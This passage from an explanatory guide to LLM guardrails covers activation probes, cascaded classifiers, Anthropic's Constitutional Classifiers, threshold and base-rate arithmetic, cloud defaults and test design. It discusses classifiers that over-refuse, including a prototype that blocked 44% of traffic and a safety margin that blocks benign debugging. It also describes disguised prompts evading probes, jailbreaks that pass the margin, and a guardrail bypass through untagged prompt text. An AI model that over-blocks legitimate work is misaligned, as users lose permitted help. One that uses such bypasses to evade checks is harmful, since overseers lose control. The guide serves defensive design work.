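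Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many. In the earlier paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

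The bank can't use a probe on a model it rents, and even the developer has to maintain any probe it uses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of its model. Fine-tuning the model, or storing its weights less precisely to save memory, changes the activations, so the probe may stop working.

Simple probes also do badly on long inputs. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 are a harmful request. If harmful tokens score +5 and the others −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4%, but it flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts, since every token is another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose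 a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

Another solution is to give the probe a memory. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe with only about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe updates a small internal state at every token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model used as a judge.

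The gap is much smaller for whole sessions, at 94.1% against 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage is finding where the harm occurs. The probe was also trained on over a million labelled passages, while the judges had only a prompt. Even so, the three judges in the study did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were acceptable. The probe flagged 0.56% of harmless, ordinary coding sessions and no judge flagged more than 0.09%, although the judges scored each session as a whole and the probe scored every token.

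Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal activity. Google's results give some reason for doubt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of attack prompts that another model had disguised, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed 21%.

### Checking a reply with its conversation

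Suppose the pension question gets past the input filter and system B replies, "The second one would suit you better." An output filter that checks only this reply has no basis for blocking it, because it could just as well be about credit cards. Read with the question, it is plainly investment advice. Without context, a filter can also block an acceptable reply. A reply that quotes a threatening message looks bad on its own, but it is fine if an employee asked system A to summarise a customer's complaint.

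An exchange classifier reads both the user's prompt and the model's reply. In the design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, it checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the conversation as context each time. The service can store the classifier's computation on the conversation so the classifier doesn't have to repeat it for each batch.

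### Filtering a reply that is still being written

Chat services usually show a reply while the model is writing it. An output filter can wait for the full reply, but then the user has to wait too. Otherwise, it must check an unfinished reply, and it can't take back anything the user has already read.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier to estimate after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. Such a classifier is difficult to train partly because each label describes a whole exchange. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, the paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5.

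Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this in their probe by giving the most weight in training to tokens that already score high. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply therefore counts much more than the shared opening. They also average the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot stop a reply. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has +6, the odd token alone would score 0.998, but the average logit of −2.4 gives a score of 0.08.

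A service that shows users only checked text has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens and the typical wait for the first one rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced the drop in token output to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

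Holding back tokens doesn't help if the probe alerts too late. In the same study, the probe first alerted after the first harmful passage in 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, and it never alerted in 168. Timing is easier to handle for system C's payments because the bank can check the complete tool call before the wrapper runs it.

The surrounding software also has to act on the decision. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a tool for running probes in live services, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop a reply, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. Operators can set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether the reply continues or stops if the probe exceeds it. In tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent complete defeat of the system to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier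 had flagged the reply.

### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap screen on all traffic and an expensive check only on what the screen flags. Its average cost per message is

average cost = cost of screen + share escalated × cost of second check

Suppose a judge costs the bank $2 per 1,000 messages and a small classifier costs $0.20. If the classifier screens everything and escalates 5%, the bank pays $0.20 + 0.05 × $2 = $0.30 per 1,000 messages, 85% less than if it sent everything to the judge. The classifier accounts for two-thirds of that cost, so halving its price would save ten cents, while halving the escalated share would save five.

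The screen can have a high false alarm rate because a flag only leads to a second check. If it flags 4% of permitted messages and the judge wrongly confirms 2% of those, the bank blocks 0.08% of permitted messages. If the screen flags 98% of forbidden messages and the judge confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Improving the judge can't raise this above 98%, because the judge never receives messages the screen has passed.

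Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. The probe passes everything below the lower threshold, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a judge. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors, by a measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

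### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its classifiers than most developers have, and the two generations of these classifiers combine most of the techniques above. The classifiers described here are meant to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues turned such a list into training data in several steps:

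1. A model without safety training wrote requests covering every category on the list, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another model removed any requests for which the first had written a refusal by mistake.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and the team added harmless conversations from contractors.

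The team then trained two classifiers on the result, one for inputs and one for outputs. When the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real requests about nerve gas. The permitted half of the list also matters because it supplies harmless examples close to the boundary.

The first prototype was hard to break, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was useless as a product. For the next version, the team expanded the permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. These classifiers reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks on chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

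### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute because a larger model now read the replies.

They then turned it into a cascade. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. Even with no escalations, the system would have used 0.33 units, so further savings had to come from the first classifier.

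The third step therefore replaced the first classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines both opinions:

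final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a score of 0.44. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. The team chose the weights for that comparison using the test data, which makes the result look a little better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

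The paper compares all four systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
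| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is certain, but the last row's lead in security is much less so because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the cascade, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and about half the time they would find one or none. The evidence that the three newer systems as a group are more secure is stronger. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and at the old rate they would have found about 19. Some of that difference may have other causes, since the team changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through.

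The same paper also gives the earlier system's refusal rate as 0.38%, five times the figure in the first row, but the two numbers measure different things. Sharma and colleagues ran 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations with and without the 2025 classifiers and found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with them, or about 19 more refused conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.38 figure also applies only to the classifiers for chemical weapons. With the broader list of weapons used for the prototype, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

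The 0.073% is a total, not an increase. It is the share of production queries that a later build of the two-classifier design refused in its first week of use, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 2026 paper repeats the 0.38% as if it were also a total. In its summary, Anthropic uses it to report an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fairer comparison is in the table, where the rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The same column shows that the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any that were rightly refused.

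## Thresholds, actions and default settings

A classifier's score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the guardrail acts. Suppose 10,000 messages reach system B in a week and 100 of them ask for investment advice. The bank's staff label every message by hand, then count what three different thresholds would have blocked. With invented figures, the result might be:

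| Threshold | Requests for advice blocked | Requests for advice missed | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of forbidden content that the guardrail stops, here 85% at a threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted content that it stops, which at 0.5 is 100 out of 9,900, or about 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the number of permitted messages blocked for each additional detection tends to grow. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks fewer than 4 additional permitted messages for each additional request for advice it stops, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks about 67.

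A strict threshold can also hurt the people a filter should protect. Microsoft grades content about self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Its example of low severity is a message from a person who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, blocks only medium and high severity by default, so it lets this message through. The strictest setting would block it, and perhaps also the message from the bank's customer who has lost his job and can't see a way out.

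### Base rates

The base rate is the share of traffic that is forbidden. When it is low, even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it blocks. For example, if 1,000 of one million requests are harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate catches 950 of them and misses 50. It also blocks 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 19,980. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 950 / 20,930, or about 4.5%.

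With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 950 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 950 of 1,000 | about 500 | 66% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 9.5 of 10 | about 500 | 1.9% |

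The last two rows describe the same filter on different traffic. A filter that does well on a public chatbot may therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms on system A, where few employees ask for anything forbidden.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If an employee spends three minutes on each flag, the filter in the first row creates over 1,000 hours of work, compared with about 72 for the filter in the second. If the bank closed the account of everyone the first filter flagged, about 95% of those customers would have done nothing wrong. But a precision of 4.5% is acceptable for the first stage of a cascade.

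### Which error costs more

The bank can choose a threshold by putting a price on each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the message is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

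(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). The guardrail should therefore block when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly blocking a message costs the same as wrongly allowing one, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose that a wrongly blocked question costs a bank $5, because the visitor calls instead, and that a piece of bad investment advice costs it $495 on average. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 495), or 1%, and the bank should block a message even if it is 98% likely to be harmless.

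The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the messages that score 0.2 are harmful. Pham and colleagues tested public guardrails and found that their scores were poorly calibrated on some unfamiliar formats.

A change in the base rate can spoil a classifier's calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on test data that is half harmful, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. If live traffic has one harmful message for every 999 harmless ones, and both kinds otherwise look as they did in the test, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. Blocking every message with a true probability above 1% would then require a threshold score of about 0.91.

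Cloud services often give customers limited information for choosing a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of each harm, which the service converts into four levels. In its sample outputs, 0.72 counts as medium and 0.95 as high, but Google doesn't state how often content with those scores is harmful. Amazon Bedrock reports confidence only as none, low, medium or high. The content-moderation score in Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI* is either 0 or 1, so customers can't use it to set a stricter or looser threshold.

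The bank can still apply the cost rule by counting the harmful messages in each score range. In the first table above, 812 messages scored between 0.2 and 0.5, and 12 of them asked for advice. That is 1.5%, far below the 20% to 50% expected from calibrated scores but above the bank's 1% threshold, so the bank should block this group. Blocking it costs 800 × $5 = $4,000 in wrongly blocked questions and avoids 12 × $495 = $5,940 in bad advice. This method works even with badly calibrated scores, provided that harmful messages generally score higher than harmless ones.

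C_FN also varies between messages because some forbidden content does far more damage than the rest. For this reason, Google scores severity separately from probability. The cost rule would multiply probability by severity, but Google's API by default blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level. Its web console uses only probability. A reply with low probability and high severity could therefore pass in the console but be blocked in the live product, even when both are set to block only "high".

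### The safety margin

For some harms, C_FN is so large that the rule gives a threshold close to zero. A developer may then add a safety margin, deliberately blocking some permitted content so that less forbidden content gets through. Anthropic explains the margin around Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers with a diagram. Each row orders requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful, and the classifier blocks everything past a boundary.

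| Row | What it depicts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | A boundary a little way inside the benign requests, as for other models | The classifier blocks some requests that are probably benign |
| B | Fable 5's boundary, further inside the benign requests | It blocks many more benign requests and misses fewer harmful ones |
| C | A minor jailbreak | The user gets something from the margin, or sometimes an ambiguous request, but no core harmful behaviour |
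| D | A narrow harmful jailbreak | One specific harmful behaviour gets through |
| E | A universal jailbreak | A whole class of harmful behaviour gets through |

The margin helps against jailbreaks because an attacker has to lower the score further. Suppose a disguise takes 0.3 off the score of any request. A harmful request that would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 lets it through but a threshold of 0.2 still blocks it.

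Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30, 2026, in row C, including the one from Amazon's researchers. Outsiders have trouble checking this because they can't see where the margin ends.

The margin harms legitimate users because, according to Anthropic, it can block even benign tasks such as debugging. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives even though they are intentional. That term seems right, since a programmer with a harmless request loses just as much whether the block was a mistake or a precaution.

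A developer can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful content through, or by building a better classifier. Anthropic improved its classifier for biology, where it had accepted a very wide margin at launch to avoid delaying Fable 5 by weeks or months. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no detection rate.

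### Several filters at once

Most services run several filters and block a message if any one of them flags it. Suppose five filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless request passes all five with probability 0.99⁵ = 0.951, so together they block about 4.9% of harmless requests, or nearly 49,000 out of 999,000. The total could range from 1%, if the filters all made the same mistakes, to 5%, if their mistakes never coincided. To keep the total at 1%, five independent filters would each need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%.

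False positives also accumulate over long conversations. If a single filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one block.

The problem gets worse if the filter rereads the whole conversation each time. HKU SPACE's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a Hong Kong college's copy of an AWS blog post, gives the example of a chatbot that may not discuss bananas. A user asks whether it sells bananas, gets a refusal, then asks to book a flight. The filter finds "bananas" in the history and blocks the flight request too. The post recommends checking only the latest message or a few recent ones, but notes that some attacks span several turns. The gradual drift from a loan to a hotel in Lisbon also spans several turns, so system B's topic filter needs more history than a filter for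 abusive language.

### What happens after a flag

A flag need not lead to a refusal. Oracle separates classification, which produces a signal, from enforcement, in which the surrounding application decides what to do about it. The main options are:

| Action | What happens | Use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A stock message replaces the content | B declines to recommend a fund |
| Redact | Software removes or masks part of the text | A's summary of a complaint contains {NAME} in place of the customer's name |
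| Warn | The content goes through with a notice | A tells an employee that a draft may contain advice |
| Fall back | A less capable model answers | Little use, since a weaker model can give bad investment advice too |
| Send to a person | An employee decides | C holds an unusual payment |
| Record only | The software logs the flag and does nothing else | Staff try out a new filter |

Cloud providers support different sets of these actions. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, masking and detection without action, with masking available only for sensitive information. In Microsoft's Foundry, a control can annotate content (report what it found) or annotate and block it. Microsoft offers only the second option for agents. The bank would have to program any action its provider doesn't offer.

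The action affects the threshold because it changes the cost of a false positive. If masking a phone number by mistake costs the bank 50 cents and missing one costs $495, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Sending cases to a person creates two thresholds. Suppose a fraudulent payment by system C costs $4,900, a wrongly blocked one costs $100, and a call to the customer costs $5 and always establishes whether the payment is fraudulent. If *p* is the probability of fraud, calling is cheaper than letting the payment through when *p* × $4,900 is more than $5, so the bank should let a payment through only when *p* is below about 0.1%. Blocking without a call is cheaper than calling only when (1 − *p*) × $100 is less than $5, which requires *p* to be above 95%. Without the option to call, the bank would block everything above 2%. The assumption that a call always identifies fraud is optimistic,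 because a customer deceived by a fraudster may well confirm the payment.

Observe-only mode, which records detections without acting on them, is mainly for choosing settings. In an AWS example, a violence filter at its strictest setting detects violence with low confidence and logs the result. If such messages are harmless, the customer can choose a milder setting before the filter starts blocking them. The AWS post that HKU SPACE copied recommends starting at the strictest setting, testing on representative traffic and relaxing the filter only if it produces too many false positives. Since observe-only mode stops nothing, the bank could use it on B's live traffic but should test C's payment check on recorded or simulated sessions first.

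### When the guardrail fails

When a guardrail crashes, times out or loses its settings, it fails closed if the request stops and fails open if the request continues unchecked.

Configuration errors on the large clouds often block calls instead of letting them through unchecked. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* warns that if an administrator has imposed a guardrail on all of a company's accounts, calls from users without permission to use it will fail. At a bank, one such mistake could stop every AI system at once. Calls that use the draft version of a Bedrock guardrail also fail while someone is updating it, which is one reason to run a numbered version in production. Azure returns an error if a request names a guardrail that doesn't exist.

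The more dangerous failures produce no error. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on its underlying model. If the model's guardrail checks for violence but the agent's has no such control on tool calls, nothing scans the tool calls for violence. Some controls in preview have no effect on agents, including the one that checks whether an answer matches its source documents. If the bank added this control to system C's guardrail, the control would do nothing and the bank would see no error message.

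What a system should do when its guardrail fails depends on the harm an unchecked request could cause. System C should stop making payments but could perhaps continue to look up balances. System B can display a fixed message with a telephone number. System A might reasonably fail open, since an employee reads every draft, provided the software logs the gap and tells the employee.

The bank must also decide how long to wait for a slow check. Microsoft estimates that each point where Foundry checks content adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Paying the electricity bill in the earlier example involves six checks: the request, two tool calls, two tool results and the closing reply. Together they normally add 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which any time limit has to allow for.

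For high-risk cases, AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* recommends a shutdown mechanism tied to guardrail metrics. If C normally has two payments blocked an hour and suddenly has 200, either someone is attacking it or the filter has broken, and the bank should stop the agent in both cases.

### Defaults on four clouds

A deployer who changes nothing gets very different protection from the four providers. The table follows their own documentation.

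| Provider | On by default | What customers can adjust | Who can switch filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which block medium severity and above in prompts and replies; checks for jailbreaks and for copied text or code | Severity threshold for each category, separately for prompts and replies | Harm filters: only customers with Microsoft's approval. Jailbreak and copying checks: any customer |
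| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail; the customer builds one and names it in the call | Strength of each filter, from none to high | Any customer, unless an administrator has imposed a guardrail |
| Google Cloud, for Gemini | Fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information | Thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, all off at first | Fixed filters: nobody. Adjustable filters: any customer |
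| Oracle | Basic filtering of outputs, built into the models | Optional guardrails, which inform or block on dedicated endpoints | Any customer can leave the optional guardrails off |

Azure is the strictest of the four. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which describes the older version of its portal, only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and nobody can currently become one. A new customer such as the bank could therefore relax the harm filters but not remove them. The same page lists the filter for indirect attacks (instructions hidden in documents) as off by default. System C needs that filter to catch the one-cent payment with a malicious reference. The bank would also have to mark the retrieved text as a document in the prompt, because the filter checks only text marked this way.

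Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. *Safety settings* attributes this to "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the models' own training covers most uses. A deployer who relies on that training has no separate check if a jailbreak gets past it. One list in Google's filter documentation still gives "medium and above" as the default, although Google confirms elsewhere that the filters are off. A developer who read only that list would expect protection that isn't there.

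Bedrock customers name a guardrail and its version in the call, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Oracle customers can send text to a separate guardrail service and act on the results themselves. Since February 2026, they have also been able to attach guardrails to models on dedicated hardware, according to Oracle's *Add AI Guardrails to OCI Generative AI Dedicated AI Cluster Endpoints* (2026). "Inform" mode there returns the findings with the model's answer, and "Block" mode is meant to reject the request.

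Observe-only mode, which scores content without blocking it, can be harder to get than no filter. Google restricts access to this mode, but any customer can leave a filter off and receive no scores. Microsoft requires approval to run its harm filters without blocking. However, it reports severity levels below the blocking threshold, so a customer who blocks only high-severity content can still see what a stricter setting would have blocked.

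A "high" setting is the strictest on Amazon Bedrock but the most lenient on Azure. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at high strength blocks content classified as harmful with even low confidence. On Azure, a high threshold blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft's overview nevertheless labels it "most restrictive" and advises customers to start strict with higher severity thresholds, which by Microsoft's own definitions means starting lenient. Kumar (2025), in *What is the right setting to allow severe content?*, described four hours with Azure support that did not settle which way the setting worked. If the bank moved from Bedrock to Azure and copied "high" across, it would switch from the strictest setting to the most lenient without any warning.

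Thresholds can also go out of date when a provider changes the classifier behind them. Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, and a numbered version of a Bedrock guardrail keeps its settings. Oracle lets customers choose a version of its guardrails and stay on it, and customers who don't choose one get the current default (*Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*, 2026).

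### Settings for a whole organisation

The bank's security team may not want each project to choose its own filters. In April 2026 AWS gave administrators a way to impose a guardrail on every account in an organisation (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If the organisation, the account and the individual request each specify a guardrail, all three apply, and the strictest control applies where they overlap. A project can't weaken the common rules, but its users may get false positives from all three guardrails.

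A project could bypass the imposed guardrail by leaving risky text untagged, because Bedrock lets an application tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to prevent this by setting the tags to "ignore". However, the sample policy directly below that advice sets them to "honor", so an administrator who copied it would still allow the bypass.

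Google's *Configure floor settings* describes minimum settings for Model Armor, a separate Google product that screens prompts and responses. A project's own settings override those of the folder or organisation above it, and a person with the right permissions can disable the inherited minimums for a project. On Azure, Microsoft lets an administrator set minimum controls for a whole subscription, with exceptions for particular deployments. A scan then reports which deployments comply, though the first results can take some time to appear.

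Microsoft suggests checking that a filter is running by sending a prompt it should block and looking for the error. The bank should send this prompt through system C by the same route as a customer's request, because a prompt sent from an administrator's test window may go through a guardrail that the agent doesn't use.

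## Testing accuracy before deployment

One blocked prompt shows that a filter is running. The bank also needs tests at three levels to find out how often the filter is wrong and whether every request passes through it.

| Level | What the bank tests | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Its labels or scores on messages that people have already labelled | It misses requests for investment advice in Spanish |
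| Configured guardrail | The classifier with the bank's policy, threshold and surrounding code | The code treats an unreadable answer as "safe" |
| Whole system | Every route from a request to a reply or a payment | A nightly job calls the model without the filter |

Published accuracy figures mostly describe the first level, or the second with someone else's settings. Those settings can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails, including Alibaba's open classifier Qwen3Guard-8B, which labels some messages "controversial". Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of harmful prompts if that label counted as harmful and 82.3% if it didn't. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested seven versions of the instructions that surround each message. The accuracy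 of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across these versions, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by one percentage point.

The code that reads the classifier's answer needs testing too. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 20% of the prompts that Waibl and colleagues sent it, usually because it wrote a refusal instead of a label. They left these cases out of its accuracy figures. The bank's software must either block or pass a message that gets no verdict, so a test should count the message the same way.

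*Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026), the notes to a podcast for software testers, recommends testing the whole system with more than one safe prompt and one bad one. The bank should first list every program that can reach the model, such as the website, the phone app and any nightly jobs, and try to call the model from each without the filter. Every attempt should fail. The bank should then run a single conversation with system C that contains a blocked request, a reply that the filter blocks after the model has written it, and an unauthorised payment. This also tests whether the customer's screen still works after a block. Finally, the bank should make the guardrail time out mid-conversation and confirm that C stops making payments and logs the failure.

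Measuring a classifier's accuracy takes many tests, because a classifier that handles one message correctly can still fail on the next. Checking whether a route skips the filter takes only one test per route until someone changes the software, because a route either skips the filter or it doesn't.

### Building a test set

The bank needs harmful, harmless and borderline test messages, and it should report a separate error rate for each group. It can draw the harmless ones at random from real traffic, keeping any typing errors. Harmful messages are too rare to sample this way, so staff have to write most of them or collect them from past incidents.

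Borderline messages test whether a classifier relies on alarming words. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts. A bank could include "How do I kill a standing order?" in its own test set. It could also write pairs of messages on the same topic where only the second asks for advice, such as "What does it cost to move my pension?" and "Should I move my pension?"

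Using a language model to write the whole test set can favour some guardrails over others. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful prompts with a version of a model from the French company Mistral. In their first run, Mistral's small model Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and had the highest score by a wide margin. They suspected that it was responding to the related model's style, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 generated prompts. Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other guardrail's score changed materially.

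Using a model to select prompts may cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose which generated prompts to keep, and as a guardrail it later detected 77.4% of those prompts but only 57.8% of the others. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it tended to select prompts that are easy for Claude models to detect. The bank should therefore not use its guardrail model to write or choose the test prompts. In most harm categories, the team limited this kind of bias by writing 30% of the prompts themselves, taking 40% from public datasets and generating 30% with a model. Two of them had to approve every prompt.

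Testing in other languages requires local knowledge as well as translation. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from experts in six African countries, including bankers, lawyers and health workers. Language models turned these into rules and conversations, half of which broke a rule, and Google Translate translated them into African languages. Native speakers of four of the languages then checked 20 examples each, which helped the team set a minimum score for an automatic check of translation quality. The team dropped Tumbuka because almost none of its translations were usable. A bank with Hausa-speaking customers could follow the same steps, but it should have native speakers check more than 20 examples.

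### How many tests are enough

Suppose a guardrail fails on a share *p* of messages. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

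*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a guardrail makes no mistakes in 300 tests, the bank can claim a failure rate below 1%. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a mistake. Each failure raises the number required:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to claim 1% | Tests needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
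| 4 | 9.2/*n* | 920 | 9,200 |

Each claim about the filter's accuracy has to be tested on the kind of message it describes. To show that the filter misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful messages, the bank needs to test 3,000 harmful messages, however many harmless ones it has tested.

Several guardrails in *BELLS-O* flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues put the upper limit on the false positive rate for such a result at 1.3%, slightly above the 1% given by 3/300 because they use a two-sided interval. A guardrail with a perfect score on these prompts could still block nearly 130 of system B's 9,900 permitted messages a week. Running the same prompts again doesn't lower this limit. Most of the guardrails were run on the moderation tests five times and gave almost the same results each time, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of different prompts.

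The formula is also valid only if the tests are independent, and paraphrases of one prompt are not. Suppose the bank writes one request for investment advice and has a model rephrase it 3,000 times. If the filter recognises the request, it will probably catch nearly every version. The bank would still know very little about how the filter handles questions on inheritances or pension transfers.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the number by which to divide the sample size to get the equivalent number of independent tests. If every request has *m* variants, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same request, then

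design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

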